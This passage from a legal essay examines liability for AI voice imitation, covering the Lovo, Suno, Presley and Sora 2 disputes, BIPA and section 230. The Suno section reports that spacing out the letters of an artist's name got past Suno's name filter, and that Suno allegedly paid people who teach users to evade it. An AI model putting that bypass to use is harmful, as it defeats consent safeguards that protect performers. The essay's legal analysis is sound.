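Developers have disclosed little about how they screen the default voices in their products. In March 2024, two months before the dispute over Sky, OpenAI previewed a cloning tool called Voice Engine and said that any broad release of such technology should include a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent figures. It did not say how similar would be too similar. ElevenLabs announced a comparable block that year for the voices of some political candidates. Both measures apply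 only to voices that customers clone.

OpenAI's published account of how it chose Sky describes auditions but no acoustic comparison with celebrities. In its statement about its hired actor, Google did not say whether it had compared the finished voice with those of well-known broadcasters. Without naming the people in their reference set, companies could publish its size, the cutoff score, the false match rate and what they did about close matches.

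### The privacy cost of a voice register

A set of speaker embeddings linked to names can also be used to identify people. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) protects biometric identifiers, including voiceprints. Before a private company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what the voiceprint is for and how long it will be kept, and must get a written release. People can sue without proving they lost money. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual damages if higher.

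About 1 American in 27 lives in Illinois, so if the developer's 10,000 well-known people were typical, about 370 of them would live there. The developer could then owe between $370,000 and $1.85 million for building the reference set without their consent. Google could afford that but a small company could not, and the total would grow if the developer added thousands of narrators or training speakers.

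The developer could argue that BIPA does not apply to work it did in another state, or that an embedding is not a voiceprint. Yang and colleagues would agree with the second point scientifically, because an embedding is one model's estimate from one recording rather than a fixed imprint of a person. A court would probably care more about whether the company uses embeddings to recognise people, which is the purpose of screening.

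Companies have reason to take the risk seriously. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit accusing Meta of collecting voiceprints from Messenger users in violation of the Illinois law (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle*, 2026). In August, MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported that Google and Meta were asking federal judges to dismiss claims by book narrators and others over the use of their voices to develop AI and other voice technology. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a shareholder suit alleging that unlawful training on voiceprints and other material has brought Alphabet costly litigation.

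The law's consent rule lets a narrator object when a company extracts her voiceprint for training, but it also discourages the company from extracting it to check that a new voice doesn't sound like hers. An exception for screening would help, but a register of voiceprints could be stolen. Developers can use voice embeddings to set a speech model's voice, so a thief with a compatible model could clone the people the register was supposed to protect, and they could not change their voices as they would a password.

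An opt-in register would avoid most of this conflict. A performers' union or another independent body could hold the embeddings of people who had consented in writing. Developers would submit a proposed voice and learn only whether it closely matched someone's. The register would miss anyone who hadn't heard of it, and stars with agents would probably join sooner than narrators who work for small publishers. But if a narrator did join, a developer could discover the resemblance even if she wasn't famous and no listener had recognised her.

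## Who answers for an imitation: developer, customer or user

A developer can learn what its default voices sound like by screening them, but customers and users also help decide which voices a system produces. Imitating a person's voice can involve training a model on recordings of the person, offering the public a system that can produce the voice, and asking the system for it. One company may do all three, or a developer, a business customer and a member of the public may each do part. Several pending lawsuits depend on which of them has "used" the voice.

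### The recordings Lovo bought

*Lehrman v. Lovo*, the New York case about voice actors whose voices were cloned, involves both training and selling. According to Loeb & Loeb, people who later turned out to work for Lovo hired Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, in 2019 and 2020. When Lehrman asked for a guarantee, the buyer promised to use the scripts only for an internal, academic research project. Sage's buyer told her that her recordings were of test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company.

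The actors allege that Lovo trained its text-to-speech system on the recordings and sold subscribers clones of their voices as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". They found out when they heard a podcast partly narrated by an artificial voice they thought was identical to Lehrman's. According to Tushnet, they also say that Kyle Snow was Lovo's default voice, and that the company posted an investor pitch on YouTube in which it played Sage's real recordings alongside her clone.

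They brought 16 claims. In July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken decided which ones could continue.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | The Fiverr messages set a price and limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| New York's publicity statute | Continues | The clones were allegedly recognisable, whatever names Lovo gave them |
| New York's consumer protection law | Continues | Lovo allegedly promised subscribers rights it did not have |
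| Copyright: playing Sage's own recording | Continues | Lovo's licence did not cover marketing |
| Copyright: training on the recordings | Dismissed, but the actors could amend it | They had not explained how training infringed their rights |
| Copyright: the clones' speech | Dismissed | The clones made new recordings |
| Federal false endorsement and false advertising | Dismissed | The voices were products rather than brands, and the statute does not cover false claims about licensing |
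| Fraud, unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | Each repeated another claim, gave way to the publicity statute, or failed with the trademark claim |

New York's publicity statute gives people only one year to sue, and Lovo argued that the actors had sued too late. Judge Oetken replied that the model was arguably replicating their voices again each time it generated a clip, according to Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*. Customers start most of those generations, so the judge's reasoning treats a developer as using a cloned voice even when somebody else supplies the words.

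Lovo also relied on New York cases in which people lost lawsuits over fictional characters who shared some of their traits. The judge said those cases did not involve the plaintiff's actual portrait or voice, and that letting Lovo escape liability by inventing names would create "a massive, judicially created loophole". This reasoning is harder to apply to an accidental match, because a narrator whose recordings the developer never had would first need to persuade the court that the voice is hers.

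Of the surviving claims, only the contract claim directly restricts what Lovo could do with the recordings inside the company. Lehrman and Sage had asked how the recordings would be used before making them, and they had the answers in writing. A narrator whose audiobooks a developer downloads has no such promise to enforce.

Oetken's ruling did not find Lovo liable, and it left the training question open. Lovo had devoted only one sentence to fair use, the copyright defence for some unlicensed copying, and Oetken wanted a fuller argument if the actors amended their claim.

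### Customers who choose a cloned voice

Lovo told subscribers that its paid plans came with full commercial rights. Oetken thought this might have misled them, because a subscriber who used a clone could, like Lovo, be liable under New York's publicity statute. Tushnet would limit that liability to customers' own uses in advertising or trade, which would still include a shop that uses the Kyle Snow voice in a radio commercial.

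The shop would have no practical way of knowing that the Kyle Snow voice was Paul Lehrman's. New York's statute allows ordinary damages without proof of knowledge, so the shop might have to pay anyway. On similar facts, the Berlin court ordered the YouTuber to pay a licence fee, while the Beijing court awarded nothing against businesses that had innocently used or distributed a voice. Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the shop would be liable only if it knew.

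The Beijing approach to damages is fairer when the customer has chosen an ordinary voice from a menu. The developer knows whose recordings it used, or could have kept records, and it earns money from every customer. The customer should have to stop using the voice after learning whose it is, but the developer should pay for any use before then. Businesses can reach much the same result by contract if the developer promises to cover any claim over a stock voice, though that promise is worth little if the developer is a small company with no money.

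A customer that wants a particular person's voice imitated should also be liable for the imitation, as Frito-Lay was alongside its agency in *Waits*. A business that searches a catalogue for the voice closest to a film star's is in a similar position, even if someone else made the catalogue.

### Whether training is itself a use of a voice

Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta, raising the question of whether a speaker has a claim over AI training before a product imitates anyone. MediaPost reported that the companies filed separate motions to dismiss in late July 2026.

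Companies that train models on voices have a good argument against right of publicity claims. The right protects a person's identity, and nobody hears or recognises a narrator during training. A model trained on 10,000 narrators may never sound like any one of them. A company can also argue that copyright law displaces any complaint about copying recordings. The federal judge in David Greene's case accepted that argument for part of his unfair competition claim.

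A narrator can reply that the company took something valuable from her whether or not listeners can recognise her in the result. It used her recordings to train the model to pace long sentences and make dialogue sound natural, and publishers may now buy the model's narration instead of hers. This is a serious grievance, but publicity law is poorly suited to it. The skills she describes are closer to the style that *Waits* left unprotected than to a recognisable voice, and her loss comes from competition rather than mistaken identity.

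Illinois's biometric privacy law fits training better because it regulates collecting a voiceprint, regardless of what the public later hears. But it is hard to show that training creates a voiceprint. A developer that computes a speaker embedding for each narrator creates something that can identify her. If a model only predicts audio tokens, information about her voice may be spread through its weights, with no separate record of her. A narrator would probably need the developer's files to find out which method it used.

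A right over training would help a person whose voice a model memorised, but not someone whose voice it matched by chance. It would also entitle thousands of speakers to payment even though the model never reproduces their voices. That payment may be reasonable, but it would be for training data, and a licence or union agreement can set the amount more sensibly than a jury valuing each person's identity.

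### Musicians' names as prompts

Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, sells a service that generates songs, including the singing, from a written request. On August 31, 2026, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued it in the federal court in Boston. They based the case on publicity laws and the Illinois biometric law, leaving copyright claims to others. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), they say the case centers on "Suno's own conduct, not any act by a user", because Suno had already built a system that responds to musicians' names before any user typed one.

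The plaintiffs' lawyers tested Suno by entering only artists' names. "Buddy guy" produced a Chicago blues song with a voice that, they say, resembles Guy's in timbre and phrasing. Suno had a filter meant to stop such requests, but putting spaces between the letters often defeated it. Entering Tom Waits's name with the spaces produced "Tin Cup Psalm", sung in what the plaintiffs call his famously gravelly, half-growled voice.

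In another test, a prompt naming the country group The Chicks produced a song with layered female harmonies. The lawyers saved those vocals using a Suno feature that lets paying users reuse a voice, then had the voice sing "Have you driven a Ford lately". Ford once hired Bette Midler's backing singer to imitate her in a commercial, but would now need only a Suno subscription to get an imitation.

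Much of the evidence is weaker. For the name of Isbell's co-plaintiff Guy Forsyth, Suno produced swampy blues-rock and a picture of a smoky room. For the saxophonist Ed Calle, it produced Latin jazz and palm trees. These results suggest that Suno's system associates the names with kinds of music, which is different from reproducing the musicians. The plaintiffs disclaim any ownership of genre or style, a claim that would be hard to sustain under *Waits*. They rely on *White v. Samsung* to argue that a song, its description and its cover picture can together evoke a musician. But *White* involved a famous set associated with one hostess, while a picture of an old boot could suit many country singers.

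The examples with recognisable voices are therefore the strongest part of the case. The plaintiffs could improve them by playing the songs to listeners who don't know the prompts.

### Suno's answer

On November 3, Suno asked the court to dismiss the suit. Its lawyers compared a prompt to a record producer's request for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", according to *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026). They said that the First Amendment protects using a name as shorthand for a sound, and that the musicians' theory would create a state intellectual property system that overlaps with copyright.

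Suno also says that an artist's name never reaches its music model because the system replaces it with descriptive tags, so "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". The Tokyo Ticker reports that Suno also argues that the prompt is the user's act and that the training data has no field for artists' names.

The argument that the user is responsible has a parallel in copyright law. In 2008, a federal appeals court in New York held that cable television customers, not the cable company, made the copies when they told a remote recorder to save a programme. But those customers got back the programme they had chosen, whereas a Suno user supplies two words and Suno's system supplies the melody, the band and the voice. The user asks for the imitation, but Suno does nearly all the work of making it.

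The argument about tags is stronger, if the facts support it. Three genre labels contain almost no information about how Simon Le Bon, Duran Duran's singer, sounds, so any resemblance to him would be a coincidence or a pattern the model learned from the genre's recordings. The plaintiffs' names with spaced-out letters weaken Suno's argument because they seem to have passed through without being replaced. According to the plaintiffs, Suno's filter rejected the name of the salsa singer Héctor Lavoe, but the system still made a song with vocals that imitated his bright, slightly nasal voice. If only genre tags reached the model, this may be a case of unintended imitation, in which a request for salsa produces the voice of one particular salsa singer.

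The plaintiffs argue that the model responds to names across so many genres and decades that this must be a designed feature and not "unpredictable emergent behavior". But the breadth of the results shows only that the ability is systematic, not that Suno intended it. A model that learned from recordings accompanied by text could pick up thousands of names without anyone aiming for that, just as a language model does. The names might come from titles, lyrics or descriptions, even if the data had no field for them.

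The plaintiffs have better evidence that Suno knew people would type artists' names, because it built a filter for them. Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse Suno of building a model that indexes musicians by name. The filter used to refuse requests that named an artist, but now it offers similar styles instead. The plaintiffs treat this as proof that the system recognises the musician. It shows at least that the filter recognises the name, though a simple list of names would be enough for that.

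It would be unfair to hold the filter against Suno, because developers would then be safer without one. It is fairer to judge Suno on whether it fixed the gaps in the filter once it knew about them. The plaintiffs also allege that Suno pays commission to video makers who teach subscribers how to get around the filter. If Suno knew what those videos taught and kept paying, it will struggle to blame its users.

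### Suno v6 and the licensed recordings

On November 24, the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that increased their number from four to 20. The additions include The Chicks and the estates of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). The new plaintiffs are meant to overcome Suno's objection that the original four could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live, or on behalf of dead musicians.

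Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion the next day. The Tokyo Ticker reports that she did so because of the amended complaint, so the denial was procedural and Suno can make its arguments again. She has not decided whether a prompt is the user's act or whether a name is shorthand for a genre.

The amended complaint also covers v6, which Suno released in September 2026. Suno says it built v6 from scratch using only music licensed from partners such as Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe. The plaintiffs say the model still responds to their names. They say "Franz Nicolay" produced folk-punk with an accordion, and "Willie Colón" produced salsa with a trombone and lyrics that included his name, spelled with the accent. Suno replies that its current models turn artists' names into general descriptions of music.

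Even if Suno is right that v6 was trained on licensed data, that data may include a plaintiff's own songs, because a label can license recordings it owns. This means v6 may not test whether a model can imitate musicians without their recordings. If the plaintiff's songs were included, the dispute is over whether the label's permission also covers the singer's voice. Warner's deal with Suno suggests it does not, because Warner said its artists could choose whether to allow the use of their names, likenesses and voices.

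If a musician's recordings really are absent from the training data, the model could still produce something close to his sound. It may have learned from singers who imitate him, or from cover versions and tribute bands. A language model that rewrites the prompt may have learned from encyclopedias and reviews that Nicolay plays the accordion, and add one to the prompt. The name in the Colón lyrics proves only that the prompt reached whatever wrote the words. Neither example, as Houghton describes it, shows that v6 reproduced anybody's voice.

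A fair experiment would generate a few hundred songs each from a singer's name, from the genre tags that Suno says it substitutes for the name, and from an invented name with the same tags. Listeners and software would then compare the vocals with the singer's real voice. If the songs made from the singer's name were clearly closer, the name would be affecting more than the genre. If all three groups were equally close, the model would be producing something like the singer's voice whenever it was given that genre. To learn whether the resemblance could arise without the singer's recordings, the experimenters would also need to search Suno's training data for them, including guest appearances and covers.

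The result would affect who is responsible. If v6 imitates a singer only because her recordings are in the training data, Suno could have prevented it by leaving them out or getting her permission. If v6 can also imitate a singer whose recordings are not in the data, licensing cannot solve the problem, and protection has to come from checks on users' requests and the system's output.

### Elvis Presley and Eminem

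Two more suits were filed against Suno in California federal court on November 6. Vermeer (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*, reports that Presley's side objects to songs that reproduce his voice. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* describes both suits as concerning the artists' voices, but Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno*, says only the Presley case includes a voice claim. Hetzscholdt's account makes sense because the plaintiff in the other case is Eminem's publisher (The Express Tribune, *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno*, 2026), and a publisher normally owns songs rather than a rapper's voice.

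The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *엘비스 측 "수노 이름 차단은 명백한 허위"…가사에 이름만 넣어도 목소리 복제된다* that, according to the complaint against Suno, a user need only enter lyrics containing Elvis's name to get a song in a voice like his. If this is true, someone who enters lyrics for a comic song about an Elvis impersonator's wedding chapel could get an imitation of Presley's voice without asking for one, and Suno can't easily call that imitation the user's act.

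Presley's side has a better case under the ELVIS Act's rule against making a voice available to the public than under its rule on tools. The tools rule depends on a product's primary purpose, which for Suno is hardly producing Presley's voice, since it generates any kind of song. The rule on making a voice available requires knowledge that the use was unauthorised, and Suno certainly knows now that Presley's side objects. Suno would have to decide whether to block his name in lyrics as well as in prompts, which would also stop people from writing songs about him. Checking whether the finished vocals sound like Presley would be less restrictive, because it would still allow songs that mention him in another voice, which do him no harm.

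In a separate copyright case brought by the country singer Tony Justice, another Boston judge ruled on August 20 that a claim over Suno's outputs could proceed, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) explains that Justice alleges some of Suno's songs are identical or substantially similar to his. Copyright in a song's melody and words can support such a claim, even though copyright in a recording doesn't prohibit imitating the singer's voice.

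### Section 230

A developer that blames its users may also invoke section 230 of the Communications Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post by barring courts from treating the services as the publisher or speaker of that information. If a user uploads a cloned song to a video site, the site can say that the information came from the user.

An AI developer has a harder time arguing that someone else provided the content, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. The user provides the prompt, but the complaint is about the voice the system generates. In 2008, the Ninth Circuit held that a roommate-matching site was not protected for answers it had required users to give, because it had helped develop them. Generating a whole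 vocal performance is a much larger contribution than requiring an answer. In a 2023 Supreme Court argument about recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text an AI system composes would fall outside the protection.

The developer's best defense is that its system is a neutral tool, like a word processor, that does what the user tells it. This is plausible for a service that clones an uploaded clip and reads out the user's script, because the user supplies both the voice and the words. It is much less plausible for Suno. It fails for a default voice such as NotebookLM's host or ChatGPT's Sky, because the company itself chose the voice.

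Courts disagree about whether section 230 applies to publicity claims at all. The statute does not affect "any law pertaining to intellectual property". In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit read this to mean only federal intellectual property law, so that websites would not have to follow 50 different state rules. Section 230 can therefore block state publicity claims in California's federal courts. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a television newscaster, had found her photograph in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The court held that a state publicity claim is an intellectual property claim and let her sue, although one judge dissented.

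The Third Circuit reads the words better, because "any law" normally includes state law, and most states that recognise the right of publicity treat it as a property right. The Ninth Circuit's worry about inconsistent state rules is legitimate, but Congress could have written "federal" if it had wanted to exclude state law.

The split could matter to the Suno cases. The musicians sued in Boston, where the First Circuit's decisions are closer to the Third Circuit's view. In 2008, a New Hampshire court in that circuit let a woman bring a publicity claim over a false profile on a dating site. Presley's side sued in California, where *CCBill* binds the federal courts. Suno could therefore have a section 230 defence to the Presley voice claim that it would probably lack against Isbell in Boston, though in both cases it would still have to show that the singing was information provided by somebody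 else. The defence would not affect the copyright claims in either court.

The Copyright Office wanted Congress to remove this uncertainty by excluding its proposed replica right from section 230. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act would do so by classifying the right as intellectual property. The exclusion is sensible for developers. For platforms that only host what users upload, the bill's notice procedure would replace section 230's broader protection.

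### Bryan Cranston and Sora 2

OpenAI faced the same problem with video in the autumn of 2025. It launched Sora 2, a video generator with sound, through an invitation-only app at the end of September. People could record their own faces and voices and decide who could put them in videos. OpenAI's policy allowed living people to appear only if they had opted in.

Within days, Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, was appearing in videos without his consent, and he went to SAG-AFTRA. On October 20, Cranston, the union, OpenAI and representatives of several talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret for "these unintentional generations". OpenAI said it had strengthened its guardrails against copying people who had not opted in, and promised to deal quickly with complaints. All the parties endorsed the NO FAKES Act.

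"Unintentional" has a narrower meaning here than in the dispute over Sky, because OpenAI was describing only its filter's failure to block the requests. Users presumably wanted Cranston, and Sora could produce him because it had learned what he looked and sounded like. Nobody suggests that the resemblance was a coincidence. OpenAI didn't aim for any particular imitation, but it knew that its model could produce famous people, since it had written a policy against it. It would therefore have a defence under a rule that requires deliberate imitation. If liability depended on what a company knew, that defence would be weak from the first day, and weaker still once Cranston complained.

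The joint statement included no figures for how often the first safeguards had failed or how well the new ones worked, and it covered only people who had not opted in. OpenAI allowed videos of historical figures, but that same month it paused those of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was shutting down the Sora app, so the strengthened safeguards were in public use there for only a few months.

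Cranston got results in about three weeks without suing anyone. He was famous and had a union and a powerful agency behind him, and OpenAI had reasons to stay on good terms with Hollywood. A little-known actor with the same complaint might have waited much longer.

### Sharing the responsibility

The person who asks for an imitation and the company that supplies it can both be responsible. How much each should answer for depends on what each knew and could have prevented.

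| What happened | What the user knew | What the developer could know | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user types a singer's name and publishes a song in her voice | Whom the song imitates | That users type names, and how often its filter fails | Both |
| A user uploads a stranger's voice to a cloning service | That the stranger had not agreed | Only what its consent checks reveal | The user, and the developer if it skipped the checks |
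| A user asks for gravelly blues and gets a famous singer's voice | Possibly nothing | That such requests produce his voice, if it tested them | The developer, once it knew or should have tested |
| A business picks a stock voice that is secretly a clone | Nothing | Whose recordings it used | The developer |

The request for gravelly blues is the hardest of these cases. The user has described a style, which anyone may do, and the developer may have had no particular singer in mind. But the developer can generate a thousand songs from the same request and compare their voices with those of the singers in its training data, while the user hears one song and may not recognise the voice. A developer that never runs this test should not be able to defend itself by saying that neither it nor the user knew whose voice was being imitated.

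Users who recognise the voice also have some responsibility. Someone who accidentally generates a song that sounds like Tom Waits and keeps it for private amusement does little harm. If the same person notices the resemblance and sells the song to an advertiser because of it, they are using the imitation deliberately, even though it began as an accident.

When a conversational model starts imitating a user's own voice, nobody has asked for the imitation and only the developer can stop it. The user supplied the recording just by talking, and it would be absurd to treat that as a request.
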